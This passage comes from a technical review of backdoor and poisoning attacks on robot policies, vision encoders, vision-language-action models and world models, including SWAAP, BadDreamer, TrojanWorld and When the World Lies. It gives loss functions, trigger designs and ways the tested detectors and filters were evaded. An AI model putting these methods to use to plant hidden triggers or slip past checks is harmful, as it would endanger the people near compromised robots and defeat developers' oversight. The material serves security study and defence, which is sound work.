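As in the IMAP tests, random noise did far less harm than a deliberate attack. On two tasks, the agents scored higher under the earlier attacks than with no attack. *A Single Goal is All You Need* (2024) reports that a contrastive agent mostly still succeeded after an object was randomly shifted by up to 5 centimetres in each direction, but these shifts were not chosen to make it fail.

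The paper's comparison probably makes the defence look better than it is. Yin and colleagues say they tested the defended agents with only the state flipped, but they compare the results with the column where both parts are flipped. Compared with the state-only column, the defence still helps a great deal on Reach and moderately on Pick and Push. It made little difference for agents trained with GoFar, a stronger algorithm, whose returns under attack went from 8.2 to 8.0 on Push and from 11.2 to 14.0 on Reach.

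A second defence starts from SimSR, a method that gives two situations similar representations if their rewards and likely futures are similar. DDPG agents with SimSR alone scored 27.2 on Reach under attack. Yin and colleagues raised the score to 29.9 by adding a term to the training loss that compares how strongly small input changes move the representations of different situations.

None of these victims learned with a contrastive loss, and all received positions and speeds as numbers instead of camera images. The experiment shows that an attacker can steer a policy away from its goal through its representation, but not that contrastive agents are easier to steer than others.

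### Does a backdoor survive reinforcement learning?

Developers differ in how much of a pretrained encoder they keep training. *One Phase Is Enough* (2026) trains robot policies with PPO on top of a frozen encoder, whose weights never change. Freezing saves computation and stops the encoder from adapting too closely to simulated images. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning Through Adaptively Pretrained Visual Encoder* (2025) freezes the first three layers and trains the last one. *Vision Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with a pretrained encoder and keeps training all of it.

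A frozen encoder keeps its backdoor, but the backdoor may not be much use to the attacker. An attacker targeting a classifier can aim for a label such as "truck", but a policy has no labels, so the attacker has to choose a scene to imitate and guess what the victim will do there. An open corridor is a fairly safe choice because most mobile robots will drive down it, but a robot's response to a half-folded towel is harder to predict. The policy may also have other inputs, such as joint positions, that contradict the false scene. BadEncoder changes one summary vector per image, while the policy in *One Phase Is Enough* uses a separate vector for each image patch, which the attack might not change in the same way.

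If the encoder keeps learning, the backdoor could fade, but reinforcement learning corrects a network only on the inputs the agent encounters. An agent that never sees the trigger therefore gets no direct signal to unlearn the backdoor.

Robots that learn by imitation give some idea of how much fading to expect. Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements, usually after training on human demonstrations. Buyers then fine-tune them on demonstrations of their own tasks. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, measured which parts of such a model this changes. The parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the part that produces movements. So they planted a backdoor only in the parts that barely change, with an everyday object such as a blue mug as the trigger. After fine-tuning on clean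 demonstrations, the attack's success rate depended strongly on where the backdoor was:

| Where the backdoor was planted | Attack success after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Parts that barely change | 95.3% |
| The whole model | 42.2% |
| Parts that change a lot | 10.8% |

"Success" here mostly means that the robot fails its task when the trigger is in view, which is easier to cause than a movement the attacker chooses. The attack succeeded 79.8% of the time on a real robot arm, although the normal model completed only 29.3% of those tasks. The stable parts also include the language network, so the experiment doesn't isolate the visual encoder. Resetting up to 20% of the model's modules reduced the attack's success rate only to 90.4%.

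*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) poisoned 1% of the training data to make a robot perform an attacker's chosen movement when triggered. The attack's success rate fell from 86.4% to 77.4% after 1,000 steps of clean fine-tuning and to 73.4% after 5,000. Some of that drop is probably because the robot became clumsier overall, since its performance without the trigger also fell.

Reinforcement learning might preserve a backdoor better or worse than imitation fine-tuning does. It often runs for far more steps, and its training signal is noisier, so the encoder could change more. But demonstrations push the model towards particular movements, whereas a reward lets it keep any behaviour that doesn't lower the score.

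The direct evidence on reinforcement learning comes from attacks on whole policies. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025), Vyas, Caron and colleagues edited the weights of trained PPO agents for six Atari games, without using any training data. They changed one neuron in the first layer to respond only to the trigger's pixels, then adjusted one neuron in each later layer to amplify the signal. The agents took the attacker's chosen action at least 99.25% of the time when the trigger was visible, and kept between 85% and 100% of their normal performance when it wasn't.

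Two published defences, SHINE and BIRD, failed to remove this backdoor. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, an agent with an older backdoor scored 20.9 after SHINE was applied, while an agent with the new one scored −20.4. Vyas and colleagues class both defences as ones that retrain or fine-tune the agent, so the result is weak evidence that a backdoor in the weights can survive some further learning. The defences may instead have failed because they did not find the trigger.

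Researchers have also backdoored reinforcement learning robots without poisoning an encoder. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), the attacker plants the backdoor during the PPO training of a robot with a camera and a laser scanner. In *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026), the attacker passes it on through a world model. The missing experiment would train a PPO policy on top of a BadEncoder-style encoder, once with the encoder frozen and once with it trainable, and count how often the trigger causes the action that the attacker predicted.

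An attacker could also exploit a robot's curiosity bonus, because the bonus can depend on the encoder too. If the robot used ICM's formula with a compromised frozen encoder, a trigger could make the encoder represent every view as the same blank wall. The robot would soon predict these views perfectly, so it would get no bonus for exploring any room marked with the trigger. ICM normally trains its own encoder from scratch, which avoids this problem but requires more training.

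### Checking a suspect encoder

A developer can rule out the republishing attack by downloading encoders only from their original supplier and verifying the files. This doesn't help if the supplier is dishonest or trained the encoder on poisoned data. Several recent defences therefore inspect the output of the encoder while it is in use.

*The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong et al., 2026) compares the suspect encoder with trusted ones, such as DINOv2 and CLIP. Large encoders trained separately tend to agree on which images are alike, so a sudden disagreement suggests tampering. The defence learns an energy score that is low when the suspect's representation of an image fits the trusted representations of the same image. It trains only on clean images, and creates examples of a bad fit by pairing the suspect's representation of one image with the trusted representations of another. A related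 network can also replace a suspicious representation with one that fits.

If $\gamma$ is the gap between the average energies of mismatched and matched examples, and $\kappa$ measures how much the energies vary, then with a threshold halfway between the averages, the share of mismatches that slip through is at most

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\gamma^2}{8\kappa^2}\right).$$

The bound is 13.5% for a gap of $4\kappa$ and 1.1% for a gap of $6\kappa$. Chen and colleagues report that their defence substantially outperforms others against more than ten attacks on image encoders.

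The guarantee covers randomly mismatched images, which usually show different things. Even a trusted encoder represents a closed glass door and an open doorway similarly, so a backdoor that swaps one for the other might barely raise the energy. An attacker who knew about the defence could choose such a pair. The defence would also require the robot to run several large encoders on every frame it checks.

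*DEFUSE* (2026) uses public image generators to reconstruct a picture from the suspect encoder's representation, then checks whether the picture's content matches the camera image. A mismatch, such as an open door where the camera image shows a closed one, indicates a problem. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) needs only the suspect encoder and the image to be tested.

Defences built for robots have to work during a task, because a backdoored robot can behave normally until its trigger appears. *TMT* (2026) looks for backdoors while a vision-language-action model is running, including on tasks the detector hasn't seen. It demonstrates an existing attack in which a robot told to put a carrot in a pot normally did so, but picked up a knife when an eggplant was on the table.

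*When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents Bera, a method that tries to remove the trigger from the robot's view. Li and colleagues found that a backdoored model processes an image almost normally in its early layers, then concentrates on the trigger in its later ones. Bera looks for image patches that attract this late attention and differ from patches in earlier successful runs. It masks those patches, redraws the image without them and passes the result to the policy, without retraining. Li and colleagues report that on real robots it greatly reduced the attacks' success and restored normal behaviour. It could be dangerous in a home, though, because it might also erase an unusual object that the robot needs to see, such as a toy on the stairs.

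## Can poisoned experience corrupt a world model?

A compromised encoder distorts an agent's representation of its current surroundings, while a compromised world model distorts the predictions that a planning agent compares when choosing actions. Many planning agents keep updating their world model after deployment. The tidying robot, for example, could fine-tune its model each night on the day's recordings from the buyer's home. Anyone who can alter those recordings can change the robot's predictions without access to its weights, rewards or planning code.

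Researchers have carried out such attacks in simulation. The damage ranged from slight to severe, depending on how many records the attacker altered and how well the alterations had to blend in.

### How a small error grows

To look several steps ahead, a world model uses each prediction as the starting point for the next, so its errors carry over. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the error after $n$ steps is at most

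$$\delta(n) \le \Delta\,\big(1 + K + K^2 + \dots + K^{n-1}\big),$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest error the model makes in one step, and $K$ is the most that one step can multiply the distance between two states. Suppose a robot's model is wrong by at most 1 cm per step:

| $K$ | Error limit after 3 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.4 cm | 4.5 cm | 4.9 cm |
| 1.0 | 3 cm | 10 cm | 20 cm |
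| 1.2 | 3.6 cm | 26 cm | 187 cm |

These are worst cases, because errors in different directions partly cancel, but an attacker could try to choose errors that add up. Lambert and Pister (2022) found in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* that the system's dynamics affected the size of long-range errors more than the data or the training did. A legged robot that topples easily may therefore be more vulnerable than a wheeled one on a flat floor.

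Planning adds a second problem, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls model exploitation. Suppose the robot compares 500 plans, and its model is right about 499 of them but overrates the other, a shortcut across a wet floor. The model's average error is tiny, yet the planner picks the shortcut because the model rates it highest.

A model can therefore pass an accuracy test and still produce bad plans. Wang and colleagues describe an early demonstration in which researchers altered the last layer of a world model for a pole-balancing task. The model fitted the validation data as well as before, but control became much worse. Planning over fewer steps and using ensembles help, but *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that no current method eliminates compounding errors.

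### Steering a model through its own updates

The pole-balancing attacker edited the model's weights directly. Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, introduced an attack called SWAAP that only alters the records an agent uses for fine-tuning. Each record contains a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward and the next state $s'$. The attacker replaces some of the next states with false ones, $\tilde s'$, and leaves everything else alone. The goal is to find a poisoned dataset $\tilde D$ that solves

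$$\min_{\tilde D}\; J\big(P,\theta^*(\psi)\big) + \lambda\, L(P_\psi, P)$$

subject to

$$P_\psi = F(P_{\psi_0},\tilde D), \qquad \theta^*(\psi) = \arg\max_\theta J(P_\psi,\theta), \qquad \#\{i : \tilde s'_i \neq s'_i\} \le r_p\,|D| .$$

Here $P$ is the real environment, and $P_\psi$ is the world model with weights $\psi$. $J(P,\theta)$ is the actual return of a policy $\theta$, and $J(P_\psi,\theta)$ is the return the model predicts for it. $F$ is ordinary fine-tuning from the original weights $\psi_0$, $L$ is the model's prediction error, and $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker prioritizes keeping that error small. The attacker may alter at most a fraction $r_p$ of the records in the original dataset $D$.

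The problem is bilevel, meaning that one optimisation sits inside another. The agent picks the policy that looks best in its model, and the attacker tries to make that policy perform badly in reality. Solving it all at once is impractical because the attacker would have to work out how every possible change to the records affects both the fine-tuned model and the agent's plans. Hu and colleagues therefore split the problem into two stages.

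The first stage searches for a harmful target model without using the records. It repeatedly lets a simulated agent adapt to the current version of the model, then adjusts the model so that the adapted agent does worse in the real environment. A penalty keeps the model's predictions close to the truth, but the resulting model makes bad plans look good.

The second stage alters records so that fine-tuning moves the victim's model towards this target. The attacker picks the records that differ most from the target model's predictions and changes their next states until their combined update to the weights points towards the target model. A second term in the attacker's objective, with a stealth weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, keeps each change about as large as the clean model's ordinary prediction error.

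An attacker who can alter only a few records may have to change them conspicuously. Suppose a model learns how far a robot rolls per turn of its wheels by averaging its records. The true distance is 10 cm, and the attacker wants the model to predict 9.5 cm. If the attacker can alter a tenth of the records, those records must average 5 cm, which is easy to spot. A neural network has many more parameters, so the attacker can look for less conspicuous changes, but will still be unable to produce some target models.

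SWAAP requires far more access than a guest with a sticker has. The attacker must be able to change the fine-tuning records, for example through compromised logging software, a data service or an insider. In the main experiments, the attacker also knows the model's design, pretrained weights and training loss, and can collect clean data from a copy of the environment. The altered states are internal representations, so the attacker doesn't have to produce a matching camera image for each one.

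### How much damage the altered records did

The main victim was TD-MPC2, an agent that compares 512 possible action sequences over three steps, carries out the first action of the best one and then plans again. Its world model had trained on a million clean records. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned it on 5,000 more, of which the attacker could alter 500. Across twelve simulated tasks, the average return fell by between 4% and 25%. The table shows five of them, averaged over ten seeds:

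| Task | Clean data | Altered towards a random target | SWAAP | Target model installed directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog-Run | 637 | 607 | 478 | 270 |
| Pen-Twirl | 3,574 | 3,024 | 2,771 | 2,743 |
| Humanoid-Walk | 868 | 826 | 775 | 307 |
| Push | 1,784 | 1,476 | 1,641 | 1,464 |
| Cheetah-Run | 838 | 830 | 806 | 389 |

The random version skips the search for a harmful model and steers the victim towards randomly distorted outcomes. It did more damage than SWAAP on Push, so the search doesn't always help. In the last column, the attacker can replace the victim's model outright. On most tasks, replacing the model did much more damage than altering a tenth of the records.

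These settings favoured stealth over damage, especially on Humanoid-Walk, where $\alpha$ was 0.99. With $\alpha$ at 0.9, the same task gave these results for different shares of altered records:

| Share of records altered | Average return |
|---|---|
| None | 866 |
| 1% | 844 |
| 5% | 739 |
| 10% | 521 |
| 20% | 317 |
| 30% | 242 |

The figures in this second table are less certain because their spread was measured across test episodes rather than seeds. At 10%, the standard deviation was 332, so a company that watched only a few episodes could misjudge the damage.

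Adding clean data helped only slowly. The return was 679 with 500 altered records among 25,000 (2%), lower than the 739 with 250 altered records among 5,000 (5%), so the number of altered records seems to matter as well as their share.

The attack did far more harm when the agent planned further ahead. It cut the average return over ten episodes on Humanoid-Walk from 855 to 594 with three-step plans, and from 687 to 49 with six-step plans. This is consistent with compounding error, although longer plans are also harder to search. With nine-step plans, even the clean agent scored only 37, and doubling the number of action sequences to 1,024 raised this to 385.

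Hu and colleagues also attacked DINO-WM, which makes its predictions in the representation of a pretrained image encoder. On Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block to a goal position, altering 15% of the records lowered the success rate from 92% to 77%. The target model itself had a success rate of 72%.

In a gray-box test, the attacker prepared the records using a world model trained for one task, while the victim was a multi-task model with a different encoder. The victim's average return fell from 1,380 to 1,115 on the attacker's task and from 1,290 to 1,064 on another. The standard deviations ranged from 382 to 692, so this is only weak evidence that the attack works without the victim's weights.

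### Why the tested filters failed

A developer could compare each new record with the clean model's prediction and reject large mismatches. SWAAP's stealth term is designed to evade this defence. On Humanoid-Walk, the average relative mismatch was 0.090 both before and after poisoning.

Hu and colleagues also tried CUSUM, a detector that adds up unusually large errors along a whole trajectory, so that many small anomalies can trigger an alarm. They measured it by AUC, the probability that a poisoned trajectory gets a higher score than a clean one, for which 0.5 is chance:

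| Task | $\alpha$ | AUC | Poisoned trajectories caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 0.1 | 0.864 | 40% | 6% |
| Push | 0.9 | 0.509 | 8% | 6% |
| Humanoid-Walk | 0.1 | 0.665 | 20% | 10% |
| Humanoid-Walk | 0.9 | 0.520 | 10% | 10% |

The detector had some success against careless poisoning and almost none against the stealthier version. The Humanoid-Walk test used only ten clean and ten poisoned trajectories, so each trajectory changes the rates by ten percentage points.

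TRIM, a robust training method, made the damage worse. It repeatedly discards the records that deviate most from a reference model, in this case a fifth of them. TRIM lowered the average return under attack on Humanoid-Walk from 521 to 183. Hu and colleagues suspect that the altered records lead TRIM to throw out clean ones. TRIM also lowered the return from 727 to 599 under a simpler attack, which copied the target model's predictions straight into the records. Discarding surprising records may remove the evidence that would have corrected the model.

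Checking the model after fine-tuning looks more promising. On Push, the poisoned model's relative prediction error was 0.171, versus 0.080 for the clean model. The difference was smaller on Humanoid-Walk, at 0.110 versus 0.092. Hu and colleagues point out that monitoring a deployed agent may reveal the problem only after the agent has done harm. The robot company could instead run each updated model in a test flat before sending it to homes, though nobody has tested how reliably this would catch SWAAP.

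There is also a theoretical defence. Ye, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption*, gave less weight to records about which the model is uncertain. They proved that the agent's regret, the total return it loses compared with the best policy, grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{T} + C,$$

where $T$ is the number of episodes and $C$ is the total amount of corruption. If $C$ stays fixed, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. If the attacker corrupts the same share of every night's data, $C$ grows in proportion to $T$ and the guarantee no longer promises this. Ye and colleagues also proved that some cost proportional to $C$ is unavoidable.

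Their theorem doesn't cover SWAAP, because it assumes that the attacker can change only the probabilities of outcomes that were already possible. SWAAP can insert a next state that would never occur. The method may also work poorly for curious agents, because they seek out the unfamiliar experience it treats as least reliable.

However, curiosity might help an agent recover. If the robot has learned from altered records that a door leads nowhere, walking through the door produces a large prediction error and therefore a large bonus. This gives the robot a reason to go back and collect correct data. Recovery would work only if the attacker stopped altering the records. No one has tested SWAAP on a curious agent.

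### A rider who disappears

SWAAP lowers an agent's score in general, but an attacker may want to cause a particular mistake. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) poisoned a video world model for self-driving cars. Each training clip had four input frames and four frames for the model to predict. In 5% of clips, the attack inserted an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet into the input frames and left the other four unchanged, so the model learned that such riders vanish.

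When the rider appeared in all four input frames, the model predicted a future without the rider 92.5% of the time. A separate module used the model's representations to plan the car's path. Although this module had trained only on correct driving data, its planned path kept the car going in 90.3% of tests where the car should have slowed or stopped. Shuai and colleagues compared planned paths with safe ones but did not let the system drive, so the experiment did not measure how many collisions would follow.

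Someone who watched a whole poisoned clip might notice the rider disappear. Other attacks use video that looks normal.

### Video that becomes harmful inside a world model

Robot developers increasingly use world models to expand small sets of recordings into much larger sets of synthetic training data. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* considers a dishonest company that sells recordings of people operating robots by remote control. The recordings show safe behaviour, and a robot trained on them directly would behave safely. However, the seller has faintly altered the colours of some frames, and the changes do harm only when a world model generates synthetic data from those frames. The seller needs white-box access to that world model, which is plausible because many developers will probably use the same public models.

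Visual Transition Hijacking attacks world models that predict the result of each action. When a policy trains on predictions that start from an altered frame, the attacker's target action leads to a normal prediction, while other actions lead to incoherent ones. The policy therefore learns to choose the target action when the attacker's trigger appears. Daze, the malicious simulator described earlier, similarly penalises an agent for not taking the target action, but Visual Transition Hijacking uses a genuine world model and alters only its input.

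The researchers trained PPO policies inside DINO-WM on a small navigation task called Single Wall, altering 5% of the starting states, then tested them in the task's original simulator. Over five seeds, the poisoned policies did as well as clean ones when the trigger was absent, but chose the target action much more often than clean policies did when it was present. In the paper's example, the agent ran into the bottom right corner instead of reaching its goal.

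R2-Dreamer, a different world model, was harder to attack. Even when it received an image of pure noise, it produced a believable sequence of events. The original attack only moved it to some other valid state, which might be better or worse for the agent. The researchers had to add a term that used the model's critic, the part that estimates future reward, to make disobedience lead to bad states. They also had to alter 25% of the starting states:

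| Task | Distance from target action, clean policy | Distance, poisoned policy | Normal return, clean | Normal return, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swing Up | 0.49 | 0.08 | 166 | 256 |
| Reacher Easy | 1.41 | 0.51 | 626 | 629 |

The trigger moved the policies' actions closer to the target without lowering normal returns. But a seller whose altered frames make up 25% of all starting points is a much stronger attacker than one whose frames make up 5%.

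Visual Prompt Hijacking attacks world models that generate a video from an image and a written instruction. It alters the image so that the model follows a safe instruction as if it were a dangerous one. For example, a developer asks for a video of a robot arm putting a toy train in a gift box, and the model shows the arm putting in a bomb.

The researchers tested this on Cosmos-Predict 2.5, which they had fine-tuned on simulated robot tasks. They used nine objects that would be dangerous in the wrong place, including a gun in the gift box, cardboard on a stove and a fork in a microwave. For each object and setting, they generated 20 videos, from five altered images with four random seeds each, and judged them by eye:

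| Camera angle | Instruction | Average success over nine objects | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | Vague | 42% | 5% to 100% |
| Unfamiliar | Specific | 26% | 0% to 95% |
| Familiar | Vague | 15% | 0% to 50% |
| Familiar | Specific | 4% | 0% to 25% |

Without an attack, the model showed the dangerous action in about 1% of videos from either angle. A single video changes an object's result by five percentage points, so small differences between objects mean little. It is clearer that the attack works best when the model gets unfamiliar input or a vague instruction. A developer can write more specific instructions, but the seller chooses the scenes and camera angles.

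The researchers corrupted training videos with this method but did not compromise a complete robot policy. They found the generated videos too unreliable, with objects appearing from nowhere or the arm gripping them in impossible ways. The network meant to infer the robot's actions from each video also failed on the new scenes.

### Checking experience before the model learns from it

A developer can first check for SWAAP by testing whether the next state in each record of a continuous recording equals the current state in the following record. The basic version of SWAAP changes only the next state, so the two no longer match. Hu and colleagues built a version that changes both. With 5% of records altered, it lowered the return on Humanoid-Walk from 868 to 784 and raised the average mismatch in the data to 0.102. The check wouldn't stop the attack, but it would force the attacker to use a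 weaker and slightly more visible version. It also requires the developer to keep recordings in order instead of storing them as separate records.

Wang and colleagues recommend keeping new experience in an isolated buffer until it has passed such checks, and logging where each item came from and which model versions used it. The log can't prevent poisoning, but it lets the developer quarantine a suspicious source or undo an update. Wang and colleagues also warn against deleting everything unusual, because rare events such as an emergency stop are often the ones a robot most needs to learn from.

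In their survey of world-model security, Liu and colleagues say that developers should check whether generated video obeys physics and safety constraints, because a poisoned video can still look realistic. Current automatic checks do this poorly. The safety filter supplied with Cosmos-Predict 2.5 allowed a direct request to pick up a handgun and missed the hijacked images. The hijacking researchers also asked Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images and video, to label videos in which the arm picked up the dangerous item, with ten videos per object. It labeled all ten correctly for the oil and for the cardboard, but only one of ten for the fork.

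Some of these videos would also confuse a human reviewer. In many successful attacks, the dangerous object changed into the requested one as the arm reached for it. In one case, a cheese grater became a steak. The video then appears to show a safe action, but a real robot trained on those movements would pick up the grater. A reviewer would have to compare the video with the original scene to notice. None of these data checks would help if the supplier had planted a backdoor in the world model's weights, as in *TrojanWorld* (2026).

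After an attack, the developer has to work out which network learned from the bad data. SWAAP changes the world model, so restoring an earlier copy removes the poison if the developer also deletes the altered records. Visual Transition Hijacking leaves the world model unchanged, so the developer has to retrain the policy instead. A robot that learns every night could need both repairs, because a corrupted model leads to different actions, which produce different recordings for the next update. Wang and colleagues found no experiment that follows an attack through repeated cycles, so it isn't known whether the damage would grow or fade.

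## Can a downloaded world model hide a backdoor?

An attacker who supplies the world model doesn't have to slip altered recordings into anyone's training data. Developers have good reasons to use a supplier's model. Training Cosmos-Predict 2.5 took 4,096 high-end H100 chips, according to *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines*, and collecting experience on real robots is slow and can damage them. A company that downloads a model will probably test it on its own tasks before putting it to use, but a model with a backdoor would still get normal scores.

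Inspecting the model's predictions may not reveal a backdoor either. Some world models predict the future as images, which a person can check. Others predict only lists of numbers, and Wang and colleagues point out that people may not be able to see directly what information those numbers contain.

### Changing only the world model

*TrojanWorld* (September 2026) planted a backdoor in only the world model. The supplier first trains a normal agent, which has a world model and a decision module that uses the model's predictions to choose actions. It then freezes the decision module and continues training the world model. The trigger is a plain magenta sphere in the scene. The agent sees it through its ordinary camera, so the attacker doesn't have to edit any images.

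The attacker wants the altered weights $\theta^*$ to satisfy

$$a_{\theta^*}(h) \approx \begin{cases} a_{\theta_0}(h) & \text{if the sphere has never appeared,} \\ a^\dagger & \text{if the sphere is in view or has recently gone.} \end{cases}$$

Here $h$ is the history of observations and actions, $a_\theta(h)$ is the action the whole agent takes, $\theta_0$ are the original weights, and $a^\dagger$ is the attacker's target action. The training loss combines three aims with the model's ordinary prediction loss $L_{wm}$:

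$$L(\theta) = L_{wm} + L_f + \lambda_a L_a + \lambda_c L_c .$$

- $L_a$ makes the frozen decision module choose the target action while the sphere is in view.
- $L_f$ keeps the agent's choices the same when there has been no sphere.
- $L_c$ makes the agent keep choosing the target action after the sphere has gone.

How the supplier pursues these aims depends on the decision module. DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer use an actor, a network that turns the world model's internal state directly into an action. The supplier can measure how far that action is from the target and use gradients to trace the error back through the frozen actor to the world model's weights.

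Gradients can't pass through TD-MPC2's search for the best-scoring plan, so the supplier changes the plans' scores instead. For each strong competing first action $b$, the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; \eta + G(b,\bar u) - G(a^\dagger,\bar u)\big),$$

where $G$ is the score of a plan, $\bar u$ is a list of later actions that both plans share, and $\eta$ is a margin. Suppose the margin is 1, the target plan scores 7 and its competitor scores 9. The loss is then 3, and it reaches zero once the target plan leads by 1. Only the difference between the scores matters, so $L_f$ likewise preserves the differences between clean plans' scores, not the scores themselves. It also preserves the action that TD-MPC2 uses to start its search.

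### How well the sphere controlled the agents

The researchers tested two tasks from each of four simulated benchmarks: DeepMind Control (moving bodies), MetaWorld (a robot arm), MyoSuite (limbs driven by muscles) and RoboDesk (a robot at a desk). They didn't test TD-MPC2 on MyoSuite. The sphere appeared halfway through each episode and stayed for about 16% of it. The target action set every motor command to 0.5.

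They measured the typical distance between the agent's commands and the target. If every command is off by 0.1, the deviation is 0.1. Agents without a backdoor had average deviations between 0.75 and 1.19 while the sphere was in view. The table shows the backdoored agents, with the loss in task performance caused by showing the sphere. That loss is a share of the normal return on DeepMind Control and of the normal success rate elsewhere:

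| Agent | Benchmark | Deviation, sphere in view | Deviation, sphere gone | Task loss | Task loss without a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | DeepMind Control | 0.030 | 0.138 | 45% | 0% |
| DreamerV3 | MetaWorld | 0.277 | 0.251 | 50% | 10% |
| DreamerV3 | MyoSuite | 0.213 | 0.020 | 50% | 0% |
| DreamerV3 | RoboDesk | 0.322 | 0.305 | 55% | 5% |
| R2-Dreamer | DeepMind Control | 0.026 | 0.033 | 47% | 0% |
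| R2-Dreamer | MetaWorld | 0.306 | 0.250 | 70% | 20% |
| R2-Dreamer | MyoSuite | 0.168 | 0.014 | 50% | 25% |
| R2-Dreamer | RoboDesk | 0.319 | 0.379 | 90% | 0% |
| TD-MPC2 | DeepMind Control | 0.217 | 0.866 | 18% | 1% |
| TD-MPC2 | MetaWorld | 0.423 | 0.702 | 45% | 0% |
| TD-MPC2 | RoboDesk | 0.094 | 0.981 | 6% | 0% |

The lowest deviation, 0.026, is much better than the typical result. Each condition had only ten episodes per task, so small differences in task loss mean little.

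A backdoor can control the agent's actions without ruining the task. On MyoSuite, the success rate fell by 100% in an object-holding task, but the average drop over two tasks was 50%. Success in the other task, turning a key, therefore apparently didn't fall, even though DreamerV3 kept pushing in the target direction after the sphere had disappeared. In a RoboDesk task, by contrast, the target action undid a success the agent had already achieved.

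Without the sphere, the backdoored agents kept at least 98.8% of their normal return. This figure averages two tasks per benchmark, and losses on single tasks were sometimes slightly larger. DreamerV3 lost 2% to 4% on Finger Spin, a DeepMind Control task. TD-MPC2's normal return on RoboDesk rose from 313 to 398, perhaps because of the extra training, so it's hard to tell how much the backdoor itself reduced performance there.

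The effect outlasted the sphere in DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer, which carry an internal memory from step to step. Most of this persistence came from the third aim. When the researchers removed $L_c$, DreamerV3's deviation on Finger Spin after the sphere disappeared rose from 0.008 to 0.799. TD-MPC2 plans from only a short stretch of recent observations and mostly returned to normal. An attacker can get around this by keeping the sphere visible for the whole episode, which raised TD-MPC2's task loss on Finger Spin from 18% to 99.8%.

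### A buyer who trains a new controller

Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Lies*, designed a backdoor that survives when a buyer keeps a downloaded world model but replaces the decision module. The attacker controls only the released world model. The buyer chooses the task and trains on clean data that never contains the trigger. Shuai and colleagues had already misled a driving module trained on clean data by making an obstacle vanish from the world model's predictions. The 2026 attack instead aims to make the agent take a specific action.

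For agents with a learned actor, the attacker builds a trap into the world model:

1. The encoder gives every image that contains the trigger the same internal state, $z^*$. The attacker chooses $z^*$ by averaging states from clean runs, so that it resembles ones the buyer's actor will meet in training.
2. From $z^*$, the model predicts that the target action leads back to $z^*$.
3. It predicts that any other action leads to a bad state.
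4. It predicts that no action leads out of the bad state.

Suppose the buyer's reward model gives 0.5 per step at $z^*$ and nothing in the bad state. With a discount factor of 0.99, repeating the target action is worth 50, while any other action is worth only the 0.5 from the first step. The buyer's actor therefore learns the target action by itself, from imagined experience that never includes the trigger. The attacker doesn't know the buyer's reward, so the attack works only if that reward makes the bad state worth less than $z^*$.

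This trap doesn't work on a planner that starts a new search at every step. LeWorldModel, the planning system in these experiments, samples action sequences, keeps the best-scoring ones, samples again around them and repeats. The attacker instead trains the world model against a smoothed, differentiable version of this search until the search settles on the target action. The backdoor also worked when the user changed the number of samples or repetitions.

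The table shows success rates for the planner tasks and returns for the actor tasks. Alignment is 1 if the action points exactly in the target direction and about 0 if it is unrelated. For the last column, Riaño and colleagues showed the same trigger to separate clean models that they had fine-tuned:

| Task | Normal, clean model | Normal, backdoored | Backdoored, with trigger | Alignment | Separate clean model, without and with trigger |
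|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (planner) | 81% | 78% | 11% | 0.95 | 81%, 52% |
| TwoRoom (planner) | 88% | 87% | 29% | 0.89 | 87%, 87% |
| PushT (planner) | 90% | 82% | 1% | 0.88 | 96%, 94% |
| Cube (planner) | 72% | 67% | 25% | 0.69 | 68%, 60% |
| Walker walk (actor) | 958 | 961 | 42 | 1.00 | 940, 940 |
| Cheetah run (actor) | 874 | 861 | 1 | 1.00 | 887, 875 |
| Quadruped walk (actor) | 697 | 519 | 209 | 0.95 | 591, 585 |
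| Walker run (actor) | 491 | 445 | 40 | 0.33 | 579, 540 |

On Reacher, the trigger alone considerably reduced a clean model's performance, so the backdoor doesn't explain the whole drop. For Walker run, the attacker had prepared the model for walking, but the buyer trained the actor to run. Four of the six joints followed the target and two moved almost exactly the opposite way, which gives an alignment of about (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. The attacker lost precise control but still ruined the agent's performance.

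The backdoor was usually hard to notice. Riaño and colleagues compared four backdoored models with seven clean ones on prediction accuracy and similar measures, and only one backdoored model fell outside the normal range. The quadruped's normal return fell by a quarter, but a user without a clean model for comparison might not know what return to expect.

This backdoor stopped working when the trigger disappeared, unlike the magenta sphere's influence on DreamerV3. In a Reacher test, alignment averaged 0.88 while the trigger was present and 0.06 afterwards, and the agent then finished its task.

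The attack in *TrojanWorld* works only if the buyer keeps the supplied decision module, but an object can activate the backdoor. The attack in *When the World Lies* does not have this requirement, but most of the triggers tested were digital changes to the camera image, such as a red patch or a blue tint. The exception was a change in the simulated robot's body colour.

### Attacks on a finished model's camera images

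An attacker with access to the camera images may not need a backdoor. In *TRAP*, Duan, Zhang and Luo (2026) overlaid a small patch on everything the agent saw. This leaves the weights unchanged, so it would usually be called an evasion attack, though they call it a backdoor attack. The attacker needs white-box access to design the patch, plus some recordings of the agent at work.

The patch lowers the scores of the best imagined futures in particular, which can change their order. The table shows how much of its normal return the agent lost:

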